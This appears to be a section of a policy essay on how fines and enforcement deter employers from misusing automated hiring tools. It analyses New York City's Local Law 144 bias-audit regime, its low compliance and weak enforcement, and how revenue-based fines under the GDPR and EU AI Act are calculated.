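A fine can deter neighboring firms only if they hear about it. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases naming workplaces where it had found serious violations, generally when the proposed fine exceeded a set amount. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used that cutoff as a natural experiment. Workplaces just above and just below it had committed similar violations and faced similar fines, but only those above it appeared in the local news.

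After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace's violations, other workplaces in the same industry and area complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to get the same improvement as one press release. A press release also costs far less than one inspection.

Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were mostly trying to avoid trouble with their workers, who might demand higher pay, organize or leave if they learned that the job was dangerous. Rejected job applicants have much less power over an employer, because they don't work there, they usually don't know each other, and most would probably apply again if they needed the job. Publicity about a biased hiring tool might still worry a company that competes for scarce staff or sells to the public, but a warehouse with far more applicants than vacancies could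 probably ignore it.

Johnson's results are better evidence for announcing penalties against named employers than for New York's approach of making compliant employers publish audit statistics, because bad audit figures are not in themselves an offense that a newspaper could report.

### When a small fine makes things worse

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, found a case where a fine increased the conduct it punished, which the theory rules out. They followed ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait with the children when parents came late. After four weeks, six of the centers introduced a fine of ten shekels, less than $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. Late pickups at those centers rose to roughly twice their earlier level and stayed there after the centers abolished the fine.

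One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teacher waiting and now felt that they were paying for a service. Another, which fits the expected-penalty model better, is that parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often, and learned from the ten-shekel fine that the consequences were mild. Before the fine, some may have feared that the center would refuse to take their child.

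Either mechanism could operate under a law with small fixed fines. An employer that doesn't know what happens to firms that use unaudited software might be cautious, then relax on learning that a first violation costs at most $500. An employer that thinks of bias audits as a duty might begin to treat them as optional.

I would not put much weight on the day-care result for large companies. The study covered ten day-care centers and a personal relationship between parents and teachers, which has no obvious counterpart when a bank decides whether to hire an auditor. Companies already treat many legal duties as costs, so a fine has less goodwill to destroy. Violations at paper mills also fell after fines, even though most of the fines were modest and some were as low as $500. Still, the day-care result is a reason to doubt that a token fine is always better than nothing, especially for small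 employers that currently comply out of a sense of obligation.

### Certainty and severity in criminology

Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, reviewed research on crime and concluded that the evidence for a deterrent effect is far more consistent for the certainty of punishment than for its severity. Almost all of the evidence on certainty concerns the chance of being caught, and much less is known about the chance of punishment after that. For crime, then, the evidence is strongest for detection, which did little by itself in Gujarat.

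The evidence for making punishment more certain is also mixed. In Hawaii's HOPE probation program, a failed drug test led quickly to a few days in jail. In a randomized trial, Hawken and Kleiman's *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (2009) found that participants were 55% less likely than ordinary probationers to be arrested for a new crime. Lattimore and colleagues' *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (2016) tested the approach on more than 1,500 probationers in four other states and found no overall reduction in arrests. The Hawaiian result seems to have depended on something particular to that program, perhaps the judge who ran it.

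A more basic objection is that firms can weigh penalties more carefully than burglars can. A company can ask its lawyers for the maximum fine and take months to decide, while a burglar may be drunk or desperate and may not know whether the sentence is two years or five. An impatient person also gives little weight to the extra years of a long prison sentence because they lie far in the future, whereas a fine of 4% of turnover is due all at once. These differences suggest that the size of a penalty should matter more to firms than to burglars.

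I think this objection is mostly right about large companies, so the criminological findings shouldn't settle the design of fines for them. But companies also discount remote risks, and the manager who buys a scoring tool may have left before any regulator asks about it. The most direct evidence on firms comes from the mills, where whether there had been a recent fine mattered much more than its size. Those fines ranged from $500 to $600,000, so we can't infer from them how a company would react to a credible threat of losing hundreds of millions.

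### Smokestacks and hiring software

Sampling the air in a factory chimney takes 30 to 45 minutes, and a second engineer can repeat the measurement a few days later. An inspector looking at a résumé scorer would need the scores, the applicants' sex and race, and a record of what the recruiters did with the ranking. Most of this is available only from the employer and its vendor, and the employer may not have collected some of it. Researchers can send an employer matched fictional applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race, but they need many of them to detect a modest bias, and the results don't show whether software or a recruiter was responsible.

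Regulators may not know whom to inspect. Gujarat's pollution board had no definitive list of the plants that needed an audit, so the researchers started with 633 candidates and cut them to 473 after detailed checks. Employers that rank applicants with software would be harder to identify, because they have no outward sign of it comparable to a plant's chimneys and drains.

The findings should transfer best to duties that outsiders can check, such as giving notice or getting a signature, and worst to duties about how a model behaves. An Illinois employer that scans fingers without signed releases is rather like the paper mills, whose violations were visible and who mainly needed convincing that somebody would act on them.

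A reporting rule like the one for the mills could also make hidden conduct more visible. The mills had to report every month even if they had broken no rules, and a manager who lied could go to prison. A city could require every employer above a certain size to declare each year whether it uses software to screen applicants. An employer that filed nothing would then be breaking the law whether or not it used such a tool, which would remove most of the ambiguity in New York's system. Some employers would still file false declarations, and the city would have to inspect a few employers to make lying risky, but that is a much smaller job than finding every unaudited tool.

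## Small fixed fines: New York City's hiring-audit law

Evidence from other fields suggests that few employers would comply with a law that relies on small fines and complaints, and few have visibly complied with New York City's Local Law 144. But some firms published audits and others stopped using their software before the city had brought any cases, so the fine can't fully explain what employers did.

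The City Council passed the law in November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) then postponed enforcement twice while it wrote detailed rules. It held a public hearing on each of two earlier versions before adopting the final rule (DCWP, 2023). Enforcement began on July 5, 2023.

### Which tools the law covers

To count as an automated employment decision tool (AEDT), a tool must use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation. The law applies only if that output carries enough weight in the decision, so an employer that treats it as one of several equally important factors needs no audit.

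The test is hard to apply to software that only narrows the field, like the résumé scorer that leaves recruiters with 100 of 2,000 applicants. For *NYC AI Audit Law* (2023), the journalist Matt Fleischer-Black asked lawyers and auditors how companies were reading the rule. The lawyer K.C. Halm thought a tool that left only 30 résumés for people to read was arguably making the decision by itself. Other lawyers said many companies considered their tools helpful but not decisive.

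Paul White, who audits companies' workforce practices, told Fleischer-Black that several of his clients set aside their audits once the final rule changed the definition. The fines did not change, so these clients were responding to the law's scope. This is only one auditor's account, but it suggests that a higher fine would have done little for applicants to those companies, because the companies had concluded that the law did not require them to do an audit.

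The law does not cover some uses, however much the employer relies on the software. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, a candidate is someone who has applied for a specific position. An employer can therefore use software to search a résumé database and choose whom to invite, without an audit. The law also covers only jobs based at an office in the city at least part of the time and remote jobs attached to such an office.

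### What a bias audit measures

The central figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.8, the four-fifths level that regulators use as a warning sign. Auditors must also calculate the ratio for combinations of sex and race, but they do not have to examine age or disability.

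For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares how often each group scores above the median. This can hide a large disparity. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if recruiters read only the top 100 résumés, and 70 of those are from men, they read women's résumés at 43% of the rate for men. The employer could still publish the ratio of 1 and comply fully with the law.

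The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and may not guess the race or sex of applicants who didn't state it. An employer with too few records can pool them with those of other users of the same software, and if there are still too few, the auditor can use test data. DCWP's only requirement for test data is that the summary explain where it came from.

### What one violation costs

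*Null Compliance*, the 2024 study, put the maximum fine for using one unaudited tool every day for a year at $547,500, which is 365 times the top fine of $1,500. The correct maximum is $546,500, because New York City's *§ 20-872 Penalties* caps the fine at $500 for the first violation and any others on the same day.

New York City's *§ 6-81 Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule* sets penalties of $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for a third. The first two rise to $500 and $1,500 if the employer doesn't answer the charge. The schedule defines a second violation as one within two years of an earlier violation that the employer admitted, settled or was found liable for. Under that definition, an employer facing its first case might owe $375 for every day of violation, or $136,875 for a year.

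The schedule makes an exception where the law specifies otherwise, and the statute probably does, though a tribunal would have to settle the question. The statute caps the fine for extra violations "on the same day as the first", and that wording would be odd if violations on later days also counted as first violations.

Other ambiguities could push the total above $546,500. Each failure to notify a candidate is a separate violation, so an employer that failed to notify 2,000 city residents might owe $1 million even at $500 each. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Penalty Schedule* (2022), a law firm's analysis, reads the notice violations as accumulating daily too. The city's penalty schedule also treats each provision cited as a separate violation, so using a tool without an audit and without a published summary could count as two violations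 a day. *Null Compliance* notes that the law doesn't specify whether a violation is per system, per applicant or per job posting.

Audit prices are also uncertain, because most auditors don't publish them. Bias Audit USA, which sells audits, advertises $1,950 for one tool and estimates that large firms commonly charge low-to-mid five figures for complex work. SOMA, another seller, lists an audit at $9,000. These figures come from advertisements, and a cheap audit may be a poor one, but they suggest that $20,000 is a reasonable guess for a large employer and too high for a small one with a single tool.

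The table shows the break-even probability for one unaudited tool, leaving reputation and missing notices aside.

| How the city counts the violations | Total fine | Break-even probability, $20,000 audit | Break-even probability, $1,950 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation, at the statutory cap | $500 | None | None |
| 50 days of use, at the statutory maximum | $74,000 | 27% | 2.6% |
| 365 days, each at the schedule's $375 | $136,875 | 14.6% | 1.4% |
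| 365 days, at the statutory maximum | $546,500 | 3.7% | 0.36% |

A single $500 fine could not make an audit worth buying, even if the city caught every violator, because the cheapest advertised audit costs almost four times as much. At the statutory maximum, the city would have to charge an employer for 14 days of unlawful use before the fines reached $20,000. At $375 a day, that would take 54 days.

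If the city charged for every day of violation, it wouldn't need many cases to make the expected fine match the price of an audit. Suppose 500 employers are using unaudited tools. The city would have to fine about 18 of them a year at the statutory maximum if an audit costs $20,000, and two if it costs $1,950. The fine looks trivial mainly because nobody knows whether the city would ever bring a case or charge for each day.

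### How many employers have published audits

For *Null Compliance*, students searched for audits in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Only 267 of the 391 employers were advertising jobs in the city at the time, and they had posted 14 of the 18 audit reports and 12 of the 13 notices. Eleven employers had posted both documents in a form that seemed to meet the law's requirements.

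The sample isn't typical of New York employers. The researchers drew it mainly from companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, so professional jobs dominate. They also included employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot search, which probably raised the sample's publication rate.

The other 373 employers are hard to interpret because of null compliance, the public's inability to tell a violator from a firm outside the law. An employer may use no AEDT or may be withholding an audit, but *Null Compliance* also lists less obvious reasons for finding nothing. The employer may not know about the law, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have emailed its notices instead of posting them, or put the documents where nobody could find them.

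The researchers also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. That may well be true of many, but an employer that knew it was breaking the law would have had little reason to answer. One employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't an AEDT.

Later counts are a little higher. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, identified around 20 employers that had published an audit. By September 2024 a public tracker listed 25 companies, two of which had since taken their reports down. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year on the most thorough search, described in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, from 31 organizations, some of which were software vendors.

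Researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report the researchers cite. The gap between the two figures doesn't measure violations, because the software may only store applications and some of these companies may have few jobs in New York.

The follow-up rate is more informative because it concerns employers that had already accepted that the law applied. The law requires a new audit every year while a tool is in use, but Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools, and some new reports may have been hard to find.

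### What the published audits contain

The 2025 study also shows how little a formally complete audit can reveal. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all the applicants with missing data belonged to whichever group was being examined. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others.

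About 16% of the reports relied on test data, and at least one auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results probably had nothing to do with how the tool treats people. The researchers couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits, or the date the employer began using the tool in 86%, although the city requires that date. Some organizations posted each new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results.

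These weaknesses result partly from the rules. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors reported trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law was vague enough to let employers select favorable results.

### Why silence can be the cheaper choice

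An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.6 for Black applicants gives rejected Black applicants evidence that they would otherwise have to fight to obtain in a lawsuit. The four-fifths rule isn't the legal test for discrimination, so a low ratio doesn't prove a case. Even a ratio above 0.8 doesn't guarantee a defense, and publishing an audit that a city requires doesn't protect an employer from federal liability.

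This risk can cost much more than the auditor's fee. Suppose a discrimination suit would cost an employer $2 million, and publishing a bad audit would raise the chance of a suit by five percentage points. The expected cost of publishing is then $100,000. Adding a $20,000 audit brings the cost of complying to $120,000, which raises the break-even probability from 3.7% to 22%, even if the city imposes the maximum fine for every day of the year.

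*Null Compliance* cites the iTutorGroup case to show that suits can cost much more than the city's maximum fine, but it is a weak example. The tutoring company paid $365,000, less than that maximum, to settle federal claims that its software rejected older applicants, and the city's audits don't measure age bias. The settlement was still nearly a thousand times the $375 that the city's schedule sets for a first violation.

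An employer can also pay for an audit, read the results and publish them only if they are good. Several auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post them, and that in their experience many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have impact ratios below 0.8. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in *Null Compliance* were that low. One employer had removed an audit showing low ratios for two groups from its website before the students began searching, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

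In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, which complicates this account. An audit contains many ratios, so one low ratio is fairly likely, especially when groups are small. The insurer The Hartford published ratios as low as 0.33 from two pools of about 140 applications each, and warned that results from such small samples might be meaningless. Among the early audits that Fleischer-Black examined, the three with thousands of applications had no ratio below 0.82. Those higher ratios could reflect fair tools, employers hiding bad audits, or both.

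If everyone knew that a bank used a covered tool, its failure to post an audit would look like an admission of a poor result, and the bank might prefer to publish a mediocre one. Null compliance removes that pressure because outsiders can't tell a bank that withholds an audit from one whose recruiters read every résumé. Requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses such software would therefore help inspectors and also make withholding an audit embarrassing.

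A lawmaker could reduce the conflict in other ways. A safe harbor would lower the legal risk of publishing an audit, but a broad one would weaken the claims of people rejected by a biased tool. Employers could instead file full audits with the city and publish only a short statement, in which case the agency would learn more and job applicants less. *Null Compliance* suggests setting a minimum impact ratio, so that an employer couldn't comply just by publishing a bad result. That would give employers a stronger reason to hide bad audits unless the city also got better at finding hidden ones.

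### Employers that gave up their tools

*Null Compliance* reports that at least one employer said it had stopped using automated employment decision tools for New York jobs while continuing to use them elsewhere. In a September 2024 Columbia News Service article, *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, described clients that had abandoned AI in hiring altogether. Fleischer-Black heard of companies that had discussed excluding New York candidates from automated screening, but his source didn't know whether they had done so.

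Nobody has counted these employers, and lawyers' clients are probably more cautious than most. The employers also probably weren't reacting to the fine alone, since the city hadn't brought any enforcement actions by the time Schulman spoke. A firm that cared only about the expected penalty would have kept its software and ignored the law. These firms may have wanted to obey the law without publishing statistics about themselves, or decided the software wasn't worth an annual audit.

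Some of Schulman's clients worried that dropping the tools would make their applicant pools less diverse. Private equity and investment banking firms have often recruited through alumni networks and word of mouth, and the clients had hoped that software would help them find people they wouldn't otherwise have contacted.

### How the city has enforced the law

Enforcement starts with a complaint, and DCWP's guidance asks complainants for the tool's name and type and an explanation of the suspected violation. A rejected applicant who received no notice usually can't supply these. DCWP said in September 2024 that it had received no complaints.

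In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement system "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had phoned 311, the city's hotline, to report problems with hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that someone at the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's.

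DCWP had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and how companies had posted the results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook for its reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

All 32 companies came from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The agency was therefore inspecting the employers that had done the most to comply, and this method could not have found any that hid their tools. If these companies had 17 potential violations, employers that published no audits are unlikely to have done better.

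By a rough calculation, these failures together leave the city detecting about 0.3% of violations, before it decides whether to fine anybody. This assumes, generously, that applicants notice 20% of violations and call the city about every one. It also assumes that a quarter of the calls reach DCWP and that its reviewers recognize one violation in 17. Fixing the phone line alone would raise the detection rate to 1.2%. The figures come from small tests, and people can also complain online, but even 1.2% is well below the 3.7% at which a $20,000 audit pays for itself under the maximum fine.

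### Whether the agency can investigate on its own

*Null Compliance* attributes the passive approach to the law itself, which it says gives DCWP no proactive powers to investigate or demand documents. The Comptroller's staff concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the agency rarely uses it. The text of the law partly supports both views, since it doesn't mention inspections or subpoenas but lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct a violation, including by seeking an order to comply.

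The agency also has general powers that don't depend on Local Law 144. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, describes the agency as able to investigate and litigate, and its commissioner as able to issue subpoenas. The Comptroller's reading is therefore probably more accurate, although an employer might still dispute a subpoena in a hiring case. A court order could matter more than the fine, because it would force an employer to get the audit or stop using the tool.

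DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because the agency had hardly looked, and under null compliance it would see little evidence of violations whether they were common or rare. The second is more reasonable, since a small team has to choose which of many laws to enforce, and investigating a hiring algorithm takes more expertise than checking a shop's prices.

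The agency agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to make complaint instructions clearer, train its staff, track complaints, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software. But it declined to research why so few people complain or to create a process for finding violators without complaints. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had identified, though it said it might review some of them.

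### The agency in 2026

Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became DCWP commissioner early in 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff. It now has a Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations. WilmerHale's November 2026 briefing describes the department as seeking substantial sums and sometimes pursuing individuals as well as companies. The department's early priorities have been pricing, subscriptions that are hard to cancel, algorithmic decision-making and workers' rights.

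New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and AEDTs affect employees. No reliable count exists of the employers that use these tools, and the study could eventually help produce one, though the law isn't an enforcement measure.

It is unclear whether the city has ever fined anyone under Local Law 144. It had brought no enforcement actions by September 2024, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of none when they published in 2025. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's staff described enforcement actions as "rare", which implies that there had been some by June 2025, but neither they nor DLA Piper mention a fine. If the city has imposed one, it has not publicized it to deter other employers the way OSHA did with its press releases.

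Employers may be coming to see enforcement as more likely anyway. DLA Piper and WilmerHale both advised clients in 2026 to inventory their automated hiring tools. Law firms have a commercial reason to warn clients about enforcement, but an employer that takes the inventory will at least learn which tools might need an audit.

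## Fines set as a share of revenue: how the amount is calculated

New York City's hiring law sets the same fine for a small recruitment agency as for a global bank. GDPR fines can increase with the size of the firm, but no article sets a specific percentage for a particular violation. Article 83 sets maximum fines and no minimum, and requires each authority to choose an amount that is effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, adopted a common five-step method in its *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023). The method produces starting points, but an authority can still impose any fine up to the maximum.

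### The two ceilings

The GDPR caps fines for some violations, such as poor data security, at €10 million or 2% of the firm's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For others, including breaches of Article 22's limits on automated decisions, the cap is €20 million or 4%. In both tiers, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million.

An authority must first decide how many ceilings apply. Suppose an employer rejects applicants by software alone, doesn't tell them so, and ignores their requests for an explanation. These violations involve linked uses of the same data, so the total fine can't exceed the ceiling for the most serious one, although the authority should still consider all three. If the employer also left its payroll records unprotected, the authority could add a separate fine with its own ceiling.

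### Seriousness and size

The authority then rates the seriousness of the violation. The calculation starts between 0 and 10% of the ceiling for low seriousness, between 10% and 20% for medium, and between 20% and 100% for high. For a firm with a turnover of €10 billion, the high band in the upper tier runs from €80 million to €400 million, which leaves the authority a great deal of discretion.

A violation's rating depends on how long it lasted, how many people it affected and how badly, whether the firm acted deliberately, and how sensitive the data was. In the EDPB's hypothetical cases, a telephone company that gives 4 million customers' contact details to marketers against the advice of its data protection officer gets a high rating. An online shop that answers 5% of its access requests up to three months late gets a low one. Authorities can give a violation more weight if the system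 evaluates people or leads to decisions against them, or if the people affected are employees, so an unlawful system for suspending or dismissing workers would probably not get a low rating.

Firms with a turnover of up to €500 million can then get a reduction.

| Annual turnover | Share of the starting amount that remains |
|---|---|
| Up to €2 million | 0.2–0.4% |
| €2 million to €10 million | 0.3–2% |
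| €10 million to €50 million | 1.5–10% |
| €50 million to €100 million | 8–20% |
| €100 million to €250 million | 15–50% |
| €250 million to €500 million | 40–100% |
| Above €500 million | 100% |

The top of each range is the firm's turnover divided by €500 million, so a firm with €50 million in turnover would have its starting amount cut to 10% or less. This reduction turns the fixed €20 million ceiling back into something close to 4% of turnover, although the authority doesn't have to apply the reduction. White & Case's *EDPB issues Guidelines on GDPR fines* called the discount for smaller businesses controversial, but it mostly gives them the same percentage that large firms already have.

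### Adjustments and the final check

In the third step, the authority adjusts the amount for the firm's conduct before and after the violation. An earlier violation counts against the firm, especially if it was recent and on the same subject. A clean record does not reduce the fine, because the EDPB treats compliance as the norm, and neither does ordinary cooperation with the investigation. A firm may get a reduction if it acts quickly to limit the harm, or if it voluntarily reports the violation before the authority finds out. In another hypothetical case, a sports club with a turnover of €150 million uses facial recognition at its entrance two years after an authority fined it for fingerprint turnstiles. The earlier violation raises its fine from €2 million to €2.6 million.

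Profit from the violation can also raise the fine. In an EDPB example, a small credit rating agency unlawfully charges people for access to their own data, and the authority raises its fine from €100,000 to €130,000 to offset the gain. The EDPB doesn't say how much the agency earned, and its method has no step for estimating the enforcement probability. An authority needs both figures to tell whether the increase is enough to deter.

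In the fourth step, the authority checks the amount against the ceiling. In the fifth, it assesses whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The EDPB acknowledges here that deterrence depends on the likelihood of a fine as well as its size, and it lets authorities apply a "deterrence multiplier" of any size. An authority that knew it caught few violators could use the multiplier to compensate.

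The authority can also reduce a fine that the firm can't afford, but only in exceptional cases. The firm must supply five years of accounts and its financial projections, and show that paying would destroy the business and most of the value of its assets. Financial trouble alone isn't enough, because EU courts reasoned that reducing fines on that basis would give an unfair advantage to the companies least suited to the market.

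### The same violation at two firms

Suppose a staffing agency with a turnover of €8 million and a multinational with a turnover of €10 billion each use the same software to reject 20,000 applicants without human involvement, in breach of Article 22. The authority rates both violations as medium, starts each fine at 15% of the ceiling, and finds no reason to adjust either fine for conduct.

| Step | Staffing agency | Multinational |
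|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | €20 million | €400 million |
| 15% of the ceiling | €3 million | €60 million |
| Reduction for size | To 1.5% | None |
| Fine | €45,000 | €60 million |
| Fine as a share of turnover | 0.56% | 0.6% |
| Fine per rejected applicant | €2.25 | €3,000 |

The two fines are almost the same share of turnover, but they give the firms very different incentives. If human review of the rejections would cost each firm €60,000 a year, the multinational would save money by paying for it as long as the chance of a fine in a given year was above 0.1%. The agency would save money by skipping the review even if it were certain to be fined €45,000 every year, unless the authority also ordered it to stop.

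If the agency faced a 5% chance of being fined each year, the fine would have to exceed €1.2 million to make it comply. That is about 27 times the calculated amount and 15% of the agency's turnover. The €20 million ceiling allows such a fine, but the authority would struggle to defend it as proportionate.

### Whose revenue counts

Large companies usually consist of many legal entities, and a group could put a risky product in a small subsidiary to reduce its fine. EU competition law deals with this by treating companies under common control as one "undertaking". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied the same concept to the GDPR in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023). The GDPR's 4% cap therefore applies to the worldwide turnover of the whole group.

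The ruling also affected how easily authorities can impose a fine. According to the law firm Härting, a Berlin court had held that an authority must first prove that a manager was at fault or had failed to supervise staff. The CJEU disagreed, holding that an authority doesn't have to identify the person responsible, but that the company must have acted intentionally or negligently. datenrecht.ch, a Swiss legal website, considers this fairly easy to prove. Not having to identify a person matters for automated decisions because there may be no manager who decided to reject a particular applicant.

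The CJEU returned to group revenue in February 2025, in a case about ILVA, a Danish furniture chain that belongs to the Lars Larsen Group. Danish courts impose GDPR fines themselves, as criminal penalties. According to Slaughter and May's *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups*, ILVA had broken the GDPR in its handling of 350,000 customers' data. The prosecutor sought a fine of 1.5 million kroner based on the group's turnover, but the lower court imposed 100,000 kroner based on ILVA's turnover alone.

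The CJEU agreed with the prosecutor that the maximum fine depends on the group's turnover. Ropes & Gray's *What the European Court of Justice's Ruling on Parental Liability* points out that this applies even if the parent company had no part in the violation. The actual fine must still reflect the circumstances of the case and the fined company's economic capacity. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Quite the "undertaking"*, reads the judgment as requiring courts and authorities to consider the group when they assess that capacity too.

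Both sums in the Danish case, roughly €200,000 and €13,000, were far below the lower fixed ceiling of €10 million. Group turnover can greatly affect fines well below the ceiling, because the EDPB's method starts from a percentage of the ceiling. If the multinational in the example owned the staffing agency, the agency's starting amount would rise from €45,000 to €60 million, more than seven times its yearly turnover. The ILVA judgment gives the authority grounds to impose a much smaller fine, but it is unclear how much smaller.

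The figure also depends on whether a parent controls a subsidiary and on which year's turnover counts. An authority may presume control if the parent owns all or nearly all of the shares, though the parent can try to prove otherwise. With a smaller stake, the authority has to prove control. The relevant turnover is that of the year before the fining decision, not the year of the violation. A start-up that broke the rules with a turnover of €5 million could therefore face a ceiling of €80 million if its turnover had grown to €2 billion in the year before the decision.

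### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has a similar structure with different percentages. Article 99 sets the maximum fines listed below, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| Violation | Ceiling for a large firm, whichever is higher | Finable in December 2026 |
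|---|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned type of AI | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Yes |
| Breaking the duties for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | No |
| Breaking the transparency duties | €15 million or 3% | Yes |
| Giving authorities false or incomplete information | €7.5 million or 1% | Yes |

For small and medium-sized firms, the ceiling is the lower of the two figures. In practice this is the percentage, because 3% of turnover is less than €15 million for any firm with turnover below €500 million. The staffing agency with €8 million in turnover could owe at most €240,000 for breaking a high-risk duty, while its ceiling under the GDPR is €20 million. The AI Act therefore guarantees small firms roughly the protection that the EDPB leaves to each authority's discretion. The disadvantage is that an authority can't exceed this ceiling when a small firm has done a great deal of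 harm.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended the lower ceiling to "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the small and medium category. The extension does not cover fines for banned types of AI.

The same law postponed the duties that matter most for automated decisions. Systems for hiring and credit scoring count as high-risk, and their providers and users now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the deadline is 2 August 2028. The legislators said the technical standards and national bodies needed for compliance were late.

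A system already on the market on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives a vendor a reason to launch its résumé scorer before December 2027 and avoid major redesigns afterwards.

The bans have applied since February 2025 and cover social scoring and most systems that infer workers' emotions. Since 2 December 2026 they have also covered AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The transparency duties mostly concern chatbots, AI-generated content and systems that read emotions. The European Commission can also fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

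These rules don't require an employer to test an ordinary résumé scorer for bias. Until December 2027, the GDPR is the main source of revenue-based fines for such tools. The AI Act entitles people to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, but Article 99 sets no ceiling on fines for ignoring this duty, which isn't on its list with the 3% ceiling. Even after December 2027, the penalty will therefore depend on each country's own rules.

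### Revenue as a yardstick

A firm that only compares costs has no reason to care what share of its turnover a fine represents, since saving €60,000 is worth the same to the staffing agency as to the multinational. The economists' formula for the best fine, harm divided by the probability of enforcement, doesn't include turnover either, so the reasons for basing fines on turnover have to be practical.

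One reason to base fines on turnover is that large companies don't always act as a single careful decision-maker. A regional manager could pay a €45,000 fine out of a yearly budget without telling anyone senior, while the board would have to explain a €60 million fine to shareholders. Turnover also roughly tracks ability to pay, and raising a fine beyond what a firm can pay adds no deterrence. It appears in the annual accounts, whereas an authority would need a long investigation to estimate the harm or the gain. Large firms tend to make decisions about more people, so turnover is a rough substitute for both.

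Turnover can be a very poor measure of harm. The fines came to €2.25 per applicant in one case and €3,000 in the other, although the multinational's 20,000 applicants suffered the same harm as the agency's. The seriousness rating is supposed to reflect the number of people affected, but it only moves the fine within a range that turnover has already set.

Revenue-based fines take a larger share of profit from low-margin firms. Suppose a supermarket chain and a software company each have a turnover of €10 billion, with profit margins of 2% and 30% respectively. A €60 million fine takes 30% of the supermarket's yearly profit and 2% of the software company's. The maximum fine of €400 million would take two years of the supermarket's profit. Basing fines on profit would avoid this, but companies can shift profits between countries and years, and a loss-making start-up could break the law without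 paying a fine.

Accounting rules can matter as much as profit margins. A staffing agency that employs temporary workers counts the full price it charges clients as revenue, including the wages it passes on. An online marketplace that matches the same workers with the same clients may count only its commission. If clients pay €1 billion and the commission is 15%, the agency's maximum fine is €40 million and the marketplace's is €20 million, even if both use identical software to rank the workers.

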